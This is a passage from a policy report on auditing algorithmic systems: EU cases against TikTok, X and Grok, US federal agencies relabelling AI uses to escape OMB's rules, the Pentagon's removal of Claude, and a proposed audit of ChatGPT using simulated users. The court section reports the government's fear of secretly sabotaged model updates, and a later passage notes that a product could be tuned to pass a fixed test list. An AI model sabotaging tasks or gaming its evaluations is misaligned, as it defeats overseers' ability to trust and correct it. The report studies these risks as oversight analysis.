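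TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate". It said that they distort how the platform works, and that it has a strong record of protecting users and gives them direct control over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). That control is a central point of dispute, because the Commission accepts that the tools exist but considers them ineffective. The findings are preliminary, and TikTok can still refute them.

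The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, to stop basing recommendations on viewing time, and to make its controls easier to find. It has also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would ban platforms from choosing videos for children based solely on engagement.

Progress has been slow. The Commission opened its investigation more than two years before the November findings. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, 2026) counts these as the Commission's fifth set of findings against TikTok. None had yet led to far-reaching consequences for the company. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) blames a process that starts from the platforms' own reports and leaves regulators to prove a breach without clear standards. She would require companies to prove that their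 designs are safe.

Amnesty International had published tests of the feed in 2023 and 2025. In some of them, an account set up as a child's went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. Such tests show what the feed can recommend to a new account with particular interests, but not how many children get similar recommendations or how the videos affect their health.

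### Experiments without the platform's help

To find out how a feed affects people, researchers have to change what some real users see and compare those users with others. Platforms do this constantly, but outsiders used to need their cooperation. Researchers recently ran two experiments on X without X's cooperation.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 people during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feed as it loaded. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved these posts up for some people and down for others. After ten days, people who saw fewer such posts felt more than two points warmer towards the other party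 on a 100-point scale than a control group, and people who saw more felt more than two points colder.

This change is small but quick. The extension didn't work in X's phone app, so it changed only part of what people saw, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts. The experiment compared the researchers' ranking with X's, so it shows that ranking can affect hostility, but not how much hostility X's own ranking causes.

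In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) compared the two feeds X already offered. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic one used X more and moved towards conservative positions on some issues. For instance, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise the policy issues that Republicans emphasise. The switch had no significant effect on which party they identified with or on their hostility to the other side.

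Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm having led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts continued to appear in the chronological feed. X has changed its algorithm since 2023, and results from American users may not apply to Europeans. But if the pattern is general, it weakens one of the DSA's remedies, the requirement that large platforms offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, because people who switch to that feed after years of recommendations still see posts from the accounts they followed during those years.

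## AI already in US federal agencies: meet the rules or switch it off

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told US federal agencies to bring their riskier uses of AI up to a minimum standard by 3 April 2026 or end those uses. The EU's platform law sets no such deadline for platforms to fix a harmful feed or turn it off. OMB's rules, set out in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, apply equally to new and existing systems, whereas the EU's AI Act has separate clauses for legacy systems. The Biden administration had set a similar deadline of 1 December 2024, but OMB then granted year-long extensions for 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*.

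### What agencies had to do

The standard applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. A system can qualify even if a person makes the final decision. OMB presumes certain uses qualify, including diagnosing patients, detecting benefit fraud, identifying criminal suspects and assessing asylum seekers. An official who thinks a use on this list doesn't qualify must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

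The rules don't cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow the minimum practices. Other agencies have to do seven things for each high-impact use:

1. Test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects real conditions. An agency that can't see the model can study its outputs, or give the vendor test data and ask for the results.
2. Write an impact assessment covering the expected benefits, the data, the costs and the risks to privacy and civil rights. A reviewer from the agency who didn't help develop the system comments on it, and an official signs to accept the risk.
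3. Monitor the system for faults and harmful effects.
4. Train the staff who use it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give the people it affects a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback.

Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive individual practices that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical work. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it.

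These are sensible practices, but agencies mostly check themselves. The only reviewer the memorandum requires works for the same agency. The memorandum also gives the public no rights, so someone a system wrongly flags can't use it to sue over a missing test. Nor do agencies have to re-examine decisions that a system made before it complied. If a fraud model had been flagging the wrong people for five years, its operator could fix it and meet all seven requirements without contacting any of those people.

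### The 2025 inventory

Federal agencies have to list their uses of AI every year. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory, which excludes the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The health department reported the most (447), followed by NASA (425), Veterans Affairs (367), Energy (340) and Justice (314). Many of these uses were still in development or on trial.

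Part of the growth in disclosed AI uses since 2024 comes from a change in reporting. NASA told FedScoop that its count rose from 18 to 425 mainly because it began listing research projects (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

Agencies rated 445 uses, or 12%, as high-impact. Veterans Affairs had 215 of them, nearly half. The health department rated very few of its uses as high-impact, which is surprising given what it does.

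It is much harder to tell how many uses depend on frontier models. Agencies named a version of Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant built on such models, in 102 uses, and Anthropic's model Claude in 25. The real number must be far higher, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* allows agencies to report 20 common uses collectively, including drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code, which are the main uses of such models. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the major agencies had given a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini to at least 10,000 employees. Each of those rollouts could involve thousands of tasks, and the inventory doesn't show which affect decisions about the public.

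### What happened on 3 April 2026

Reporters asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline and compared the answers with the updated inventories. The table summarises the main results from FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*:

| Agency | High-impact uses | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | 1 | Reported full compliance |
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | Reported full compliance; had retired four others or moved them back to development |
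| NASA | 1 | Reported safeguards in place, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete |
| State | 2 | Had met some requirements, but listed no appeal process; had retired a third use |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 deployed | Had not met all requirements; had relabelled another use as not high-impact |
| Energy | None still deployed | Had relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses |
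| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Not updated | Had posted no updated inventory |

Agencies seem to have switched off very little. The clearest examples are the four uses at Veterans Affairs, some of which the agency only moved back to development, and a State Department pilot. Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the rules, and NASA said it had removed such uses, but neither named a system.

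Some agencies may have fixed their systems by the deadline, as intended. The agencies with no public update are a bigger concern, because they include the main federal law enforcement departments. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces against a database. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, which might explain a late inventory. But the department had known the deadline for a year and kept using the app. An agency can follow the practices without saying so publicly, so outsiders can't tell whether the app met the standard.

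### Complying by changing the label

An agency that decides a use isn't high-impact no longer has to follow any of the seven practices for it. A waiver exempts a use from only the practices it names and must be renewed every year. Agencies preferred the first route. The consolidated inventory contains 110 uses that OMB presumed were high-impact but agencies determined were not, while waivers were rare. The Department of Energy used one to skip the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos, although it didn't class the tool as high-impact.

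Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compared AI uses listed in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had previously classed as risky, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, such as software that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. Eight other uses gained the label. So most of the risky uses that the researchers could match stayed under the rules.

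In more than half of the downgrades, the agency argued that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. The 2024 rules had applied a broader test of whether AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that the new test is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, would ask only whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, because it is hard to tell how much weight a person gave its output.

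The narrower test avoids some pointless work. The two uses that Energy relabelled included Copilot, and an appeal process would be excessive for an assistant that mostly helps staff write emails. But the test works badly for software that determines which cases people look at. If a program ranks a threat near the bottom of the list and no agent reads it in time, the ranking has effectively settled the matter, even though a person was formally responsible for the decision. The Dutch student grants agency could also have argued that people made the decisions, since its staff chose every home visit. Friedler's test would be too broad for all office software, but OMB could apply it only to the uses it already presumes to be high-impact.

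### Missing records and an inspector's finding

Even where agencies kept the label, the public records were poor. Brookings found that the records for more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information on how the agency managed the risks. An agency may have run a test but left the field blank, and some, such as Veterans Affairs, filled in their blank fields around the deadline. Some agencies also don't give each use a permanent identification number, so an outsider can lose track of a system when its name changes.

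The inventory doesn't include high-impact systems that agencies fail to list. In September 2026, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, its internal watchdog, reported on one such system, a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). The agency had signed a $300,000 contract for it with the data-analysis company Palantir but hadn't listed the pilot in the inventory. Managers told the inspector general that the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though its model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and also found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses.

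The agency had reported no such uses, so by its own account it had nothing to fix by April. It could perhaps have exempted the pilot legitimately, but only if its chief AI officer had certified it. Encouragingly, it accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, but almost six months after the deadline. An agency that wrongly thinks a use is exempt won't report it as a violation, so someone with access to staff and internal documents had to look for the system.

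### "Untenable" human review

Human oversight depends more than any other practice on having enough staff. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a person involved in AI tasks had become "untenable" because of cuts. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rojas wanted AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to do the work and report back to staff.

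His conditions were that the agents have minimal privileges and run alone only on a well-protected network with continuous monitoring. He was mainly discussing IT and security, so his remark isn't evidence that his department had stopped reviewing decisions about farmers' loans or food aid. An official from Customs and Border Protection at the same event supported keeping people involved. But the rules on high-impact AI don't provide money for reviewers, so an agency short of staff may keep a reviewer who has too many cases to read any of them properly.

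### The order to remove Claude

The largest switch-off of 2026 arose from a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, and was unrelated to M-25-21. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company publicly refused.

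On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks.

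The Pentagon made the designation under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 March | Lin, in California, temporarily blocks the president's and Hegseth's orders and the first designation |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules that the orders and the first designation were illegal |
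| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the second designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks for a rehearing by the full appeals court |

### The arguments in court

The government argued that the military, not a supplier, should decide how to use a lawful tool. A frontier model is a black box, and a company that objects to how the Pentagon uses it might secretly train the next version to refuse certain tasks or do them badly. Officials also said Anthropic had suggested in a meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to its restrictions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude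 Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that there was "ample support" for treating Claude's "continued integration" as a security risk.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI can do. Its restrictions on Claude's use were only contractual. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, the company couldn't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. It had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It said the government was punishing it for stating its views publicly.

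Lin agreed that this was retaliation. The government had first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, then dropped that claim and relied on the risk of sabotaged updates. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who had written its justification told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The court also cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in April. But Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

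The worry about updates is more serious than the one about remote shutdown, because tests might miss a hidden change. But the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other black-box model, so the same worry applies to its replacements unless officials have good reason to trust their makers more than Claude's. The two courts disagreed about whether officials had such a reason.

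The rulings concern different laws, so both can stand. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, while Lin's ruling bars agencies from enforcing the president's wider ban. The appeal was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### How hard it was to take out

Civilian agencies removed access to Claude quickly. The government's shared AI platform suspended it on the day of the order, the personnel office blocked it, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks. After the health department announced that it was disabling Claude, staff received instructions on 2 March to find out what depended on it and look for alternatives, though it would have been safer to do this first.

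China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026) reports that after Lin's first ruling, the administration cleared the way for government employees and contractors to keep using Claude. The civilian ban had been in force for only about a month, so it offers little evidence about the longer-term costs.

The Pentagon had a harder job because it used Claude through other companies' platforms, and contractors had built the model into their own products. A supplier has to replace Claude with a different model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. Trade associations told the court that some of their members would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. The effects reached beyond defence. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

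It was also unclear what counted as removal, because a contractor might have used Claude to write software that didn't contain the model. The Justice Department told Lin's court that the first designation didn't prohibit this use, even for national security systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The Pentagon could ban it separately, but removing code that Claude had already written would be a much bigger task than replacing the model, and contractors would first have to identify that code.

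In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). The 180 days ran out at the start of September, but on 11 September officials still expected to need until October to finish moving classified work (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The court's temporary block may have slowed them, although it expressly allowed the Pentagon to change suppliers.

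By mid-October, Palantir's technology chief was saying that Claude had "already been replaced" at the Pentagon, with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir sells the Pentagon software that had used Claude, so it has a commercial interest in showing that it can change models smoothly. Nobody has published a comparison of how well the new models do the same work, or what the change cost.

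The removal took about seven and a half months, under direct orders from the president and the defence secretary. The Pentagon also had several rival frontier models available, and its supplier had offered to help it switch. An agency that had to stop using all frontier models because of a shared fault would have no such replacement and would need to bring back older software or add staff.

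## ChatGPT and Grok: frontier models under the EU's platform law

The Pentagon could order Claude out of its systems because it was the customer. The European Commission has to supervise frontier models that companies offer directly to the public. It began doing so in 2026 under the DSA, which lawmakers wrote with feeds and search engines in mind. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, came under the law as part of X, and the Commission designated ChatGPT separately as a search engine.

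### From hand-written rules to a Grok-based feed

The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that by January 2026 X had announced it was switching its feed to a recommender system based on Grok. Simpler ways to rank a feed include hand-written rules, such as putting newer posts above older ones, and formulas that combine separate predictions of likes, replies and other reactions. Code that the company published in 2023, when it was still called Twitter, largely used such a formula, along with some hand-written filters, though the system had probably changed by 2026.

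In this invented example, a feed scores each post by adding the predicted chance of a like to 10 times the predicted chance of a reply. A holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. An insult has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34 and ranks first. An auditor who reads the code can see that the insult ranks first because of the weight on replies. If that weight were 2 instead of 10, the photo would rank first, with 0.12 to the insult's 0.10.

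A ranker built like a large language model needs much less of this manual work. It takes in the sequence of posts a person has liked, answered or ignored, and learns during training which patterns predict the next reaction. A formula may still weight the predictions, so the auditor might still find the weight of 10. But the model's prediction that a particular person will answer a particular insult depends on a huge number of learned values, so the auditor has to experiment to explain it, for instance by giving the model two histories that differ in one respect and comparing the feeds.

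"Grok-based" could also mean that the chatbot reads and judges each post, or that engineers took its design and retrained it on users' clicks. The Decoder expects the EU's investigation to show how much of the bias found in newer Grok systems appears in the ranker. The bias seems more likely to appear there if the chatbot judges the posts, since a model trained only on clicks would mostly learn users' habits.

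### Two inquiries into X

On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users then asked Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. The Decoder cites estimates of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. X restricted the feature on 8 January.

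On 26 January the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, and whether it had sent the Commission the required risk report before launching them. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) also announced that its older investigation of X would now examine the recommender system more widely, including the switch to a Grok-based ranker.

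Vergnolle found that none of the three yearly risk reports X has published mentions Grok as a risk. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", which the law also covers, so X had to assess it. X might have a case for leaving out a standalone version of the chatbot, but it is hard to justify leaving out a function that people used inside X to make and post pictures.

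The reports did discuss child sexual abuse material. X rated its spread as a "low risk item" and considered its own controls adequate. Yet according to internal documents Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

The Commission extended its older investigation to cover the new ranker, which was a sensible way to deal with a system that changes under scrutiny. By contrast, Upstart's monitor ended up with an alternative to a model the company had already replaced, and the Swedish data protection authority closed its case once the benefits agency had switched its model off. But the extension gives investigators more to examine in a case that was already two years old.

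Both inquiries were apparently still open in early December 2026, with no findings announced. The law sets no deadline. The Commission fined Temu, a shopping platform, 19 months after opening proceedings, according to the dates in PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). At that pace, it would decide on Grok in August 2027.

X is asking the EU's General Court to annul its €120 million transparency fine. The US Justice Department applied in September to support X (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

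### ChatGPT's designation and its dates

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it answers prompts partly by searching the web.

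OpenAI had reported 120.4 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in October 2025, far above the threshold of 45 million, but the Commission took another ten months to designate it. The timetable looks like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT's search function |
| 31 August 2026 | The Commission designates ChatGPT, at 159.1 million monthly search users |
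| End of December 2026 | The extra duties begin to apply, including the assessment of systemic risks |
| About the end of 2027 | First yearly audit due (estimate) |
| About March 2028 | Public version of the audit appears (estimate) |

The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as four months after notification. The audit estimate assumes that the year starts when the duties do. The publication estimate is based on the first 19 services, which were designated in April 2023 and had their audits published in late November 2024. If the publication estimate is right, the public will see the first audit more than three years after the search function launched. The number of users also keeps growing, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of 185.6 million for the six months to the end of September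 2026.

Some of the duties, such as offering recommendations without profiling, fit a chatbot awkwardly. In *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) suggests that letting users switch off ChatGPT's memory of earlier sessions might satisfy that duty. But the answers would still depend on what a user had revealed in the current conversation, such as a health worry or a political opinion.

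Advertising raises a similar problem. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in 31 markets a week before the designation. Advertisers supply "context hints" describing the conversations they want their ads to appear beside. The DSA requires a public archive showing how advertisers targeted particular groups of people, but OpenAI could argue that the hints fall outside this requirement because they describe conversations, not people. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the Commission to state that the hints count as targeting, because they would show whether a company had asked to advertise beside conversations in which people describe their symptoms.

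### Search answers, the assistant or the model

OpenAI's user figures cover only what it calls "our online search features". Many ChatGPT conversations never search the web, and it is unclear whether the risk assessment and the audit have to cover them. MLex reports that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers asked the Commission whether search and chat are one service or two, and whether separating them would leave gaps.

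The argument for applying the DSA only to a chatbot's search features is that the law regulates intermediaries, which carry or store other people's content, while a chatbot writes most of its output itself. Marco Bassini, a law scholar at Tilburg University, raises this difficulty in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*. He accepts that a summary can be a search result, but considers it an open question whether the Commission will apply the law to the search features or to the whole service.

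Joan Barata, another legal scholar, made a similar point before the designation in an interview for *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (Jahangir, 2025). He said that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search, and that risk duties under the DSA would overlap with those in the EU's AI Act. Earlier designations offer some support for a narrow reading. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging, and WhatsApp for its Channels feature.

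However, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission designated "ChatGPT", and that its decision doesn't seem to separate search from chat. They argue that even if only search qualifies, the chat function may be a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess. Vergnolle uses the same argument to bring Grok into X's reports.

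ChatGPT's design strengthens their argument. Users no longer have to select a search mode, because the software can start a web search on its own. A single conversation can therefore mix answers that are based on a search with answers that aren't, and an auditor who could examine only the search-based answers would miss much of what led up to them.

*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) goes further, arguing that ChatGPT works as a search engine even without web access because it learned from much of the internet and meets the same need for information. This is less convincing, because the definition requires a search of websites, and a model that answers from what it learned in training doesn't search any.

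OpenAI did not contest the description of ChatGPT as a hybrid service, according to Olaizola Rosenblat. It told the Financial Times that it was preparing to meet the extra requirements (*ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, republished in The Irish Times, 2026). It doesn't appear to have said publicly how much of ChatGPT its risk assessment will cover.

A favourable audit opinion on ChatGPT can't stand in for one on its underlying model, or the other way round, because the product combines the model with instructions, a memory, a search tool and safety filters. If a filter catches most of the model's harmful answers, ChatGPT may pass an audit while another company's product, built on the same model without the filter, would fail. A model that does well in isolation can also behave worse once the product's memory supplies months of past conversation.

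The DSA regulates services, so an audit should presumably judge the product. But the auditor may need to examine the model to explain a failure or check whether a repair worked. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the law permits scrutiny of the model's design and training data, because these affect the information users get. Natali Helberger, a professor of information law, told Jahangir that it was an open question whether outside researchers could also demand training data or the model's internal numbers if they needed them to identify a systemic risk.

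For Grok, the Commission can start from its existing designation of X. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* cites a Commission source as saying that the conclusion on ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is. A frontier model that a company builds into a designated platform therefore comes under existing duties, while the same model in a separate app may first have to attract 45 million users.

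### Testing a long conversation

One of the risks OpenAI has to assess is harm to users' mental well-being. For example, a hypothetical 16-year-old who uses ChatGPT for homework might also mention, over three weeks, that she sleeps badly, that her friends have stopped writing and that everyone would manage without her. One evening she asks for help with a goodbye letter to her class. The request isn't alarming by itself, since people write such letters when they change schools, but someone who had followed the whole conversation would ask whether she was safe.

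An auditor with a fixed list of test prompts would probably include an open statement of suicidal intent. ChatGPT might pass by responding with sympathy and a crisis line every time, but the auditor still wouldn't know how it would handle the letter. Adding the letter to the list wouldn't help, because the danger is apparent only from the earlier messages. Writing out all three weeks in advance would only partly help, because what the girl says next depends on the answers she gets. OpenAI could also adjust the product to pass the test if the list stayed the same each year.

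Reviewing documents has a different weakness. Even if OpenAI had a careful policy on self-harm, records of clinicians' advice and a list of safeguards, all genuine, the assistant could still help with the letter without asking any questions. X's favourable assessment of its own controls shows how little can be learned from such documents about what a product does.

A better test would use simulated users who respond to the assistant's answers. Psychologists could help write the profiles, and people or another AI model could play them over dozens of messages. Clinicians would then mark where the assistant should have recognised the danger and judge what it did. The auditor would also need harmless versions of the profiles, such as a girl who really is changing schools, to check that the assistant doesn't treat every sad remark as an emergency.

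Testing a chatbot this way takes many conversations, because it can answer the same message differently each time. If it fails in one such conversation in 200, the auditor needs about 600 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Testing with memory on and off, web search on and off, and three stated ages makes 12 combinations, or 7,200 conversations for a single scenario. AI models could play the teenage girl that often, but clinicians could read only a sample of the conversations, and a simulated teenager may not behave much like a real one.

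Records of real conversations would show how often such cases occur and whether the simulations resemble them, but these records are extremely private. OpenAI could run the auditor's marking software on its own systems and release only totals, much as Statistics Netherlands did with students' backgrounds. But if the law covers only search answers, OpenAI could refuse, because nothing the girl wrote requires a web search.

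The results would also go out of date. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* warns that risk assessments, including those due before major launches, may be harder for AI providers, whose models change quickly, and that these providers have little guidance. A new model behind the same text box could handle the letter differently even if OpenAI didn't regard the update as a new function. The auditor could give OpenAI a smaller set of simulated users to run before each update and keep others secret for the next audit.

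If the tests revealed a serious fault, the Commission could require OpenAI to build safeguards into the app. Bassini thinks these could include emergency mechanisms for users at immediate risk.

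## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the eight cases from credit scores to federal agencies. It omits the ninth, ChatGPT and Grok, which has no outcome yet. Years are counted from the start of use, and "first measurement" means the first known test of a system's results by someone outside the team that ran the system.

| Case | Who forced the review | Legal power | Access | Years to first measurement | Years to a change | Outcome |
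|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit scores | Congress | Could order studies; borrowers could dispute errors | Credit records and a rebuilt model | 49 | None known from the study | Corrections to individual files |
| Upstart | Advocacy groups | Threat of a lawsuit | Data and a replica of the model | 6 | About 6 | Partial repair, no redress |
| Dutch student grants | Journalists and lawyers | Minister could stop the profile; courts could annul penalties | Criteria and past decisions | 11 | 11 | Withdrawal and redress |
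| Swedish benefit checks | Inspectorate, journalists, data protection authority | Advice only until 2025, then possible orders and fines | Past decisions | 5 | 12 | Withdrawal, no redress |
| Robodebt | Ombudsman, then legal aid lawyers | Ombudsman could recommend; courts could void debts | Documents, some of them withheld | None known; first inquiry after about 2 | 4 | Withdrawal and redress |
| Meta's housing ads | US housing and justice departments | Court-enforced settlement | Methods and totals for each ad | Start date unclear; first test published in 2019 | About 4 after that test | Repair, no redress |
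| EU social media feeds | EU law | Fines of up to 6% of revenue | All relevant data, seldom used for tests | Varies | None known from an audit | Mostly paperwork |
| US federal agencies | White House | Order to comply or stop | Agencies check themselves | Varies | Varies | Few withdrawals, some relabelling |

Measuring a problem didn't always end it. The Dutch minister stopped the student grants profile as soon as journalists published their figures, but the Swedish agency kept its model for seven years after the inspectorate, which could only advise, tested it.

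### Someone who could force a change

Four operators, the Dutch and Swedish agencies, the Australian government and Meta, each stopped or substantially rebuilt their systems after somebody with legal power over them became involved. Of the conditions compared, this one best matches the outcomes in the table. Operators sometimes acted before anyone used that power. The Swedish agency, for example, withdrew its model within about seven weeks of a letter that contained only questions.

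The federal deadline fits the pattern least well. Agencies switched off very little. They could avoid the order by deciding that a use wasn't high-impact, and an order to stop is weak when the operator can make that decision.

### Access, targets and auditors

Inside access helped auditors explain a problem more than it helped them end it. Upstart's monitor could test alternative models but couldn't get its main recommendation adopted, while reporters with a seven-year-old dataset helped end the Swedish model. Someone needs inside access to build a better version, but that can be the operator. Researchers used an ordinary advertiser's account to measure how well Meta's repair worked, so outsiders don't always need to see the model.

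Only Meta had to meet numerical targets that an outside body had agreed to, and the evidence of improvement is strongest in Meta's case. Auditors of EU feeds had no such targets and mostly checked documents. Sweden's agency did test against numerical thresholds, but it had set them itself, so loosely that the 2017 model would have passed.

An auditor is more likely to publish bad news if the operator can't replace it. X replaced its critical auditor with one that withheld its opinion. Upstart had to keep its monitor, and the public learned about the approval gap. But the Australian Ombudsman left his doubts about legality out of his report, even though the department could neither choose nor dismiss him.

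The EU audits, much of the federal exercise and the Ombudsman's follow-up produced mainly paperwork. The reviewers asked whether the operator had followed a process, which they could answer without knowing whether its decisions were right. Michigan's unemployment agency was an exception, because it reviewed its fraud findings after a lawsuit and reversed most of them.

Auditors' tools may contribute to the focus on process. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues classified 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners. They found many tools for evaluating systems and managing standards, but far fewer for discovering harms or pressing for changes afterwards.

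### Proposals for auditor independence

Other industries have better evidence on who should pay the auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a central pool rather than by the firms they audited. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before.

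Raji and colleagues suggest that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the fees. An oversight board could discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the same client. A public register of results, at least in summary, would make it harder for a company to hide a bad report.

The evidence on making companies change auditors regularly is mixed. A new auditor has less loyalty to the company but also knows less about it, and might need a long time to understand the data behind a large platform's housing ads. Rotation could also give a company an acceptable excuse to drop a strict auditor, so someone outside the company would have to pick the successor.

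Their survey of the research is selective and mainly about the US. They also warn that these measures may depend on each other, and that access may matter only if the auditor is independent. The Upstart case suggests another measure, the power to enforce a finding.

### Repair, withdrawal and redress

Companies made both of the clear repairs in the table, and governments made all three full withdrawals. This is probably because a company earns its revenue from the system, while a benefits office can go back to random checks or use other data. The British model for benefit advances fits this pattern worst, because a government department kept it in use.

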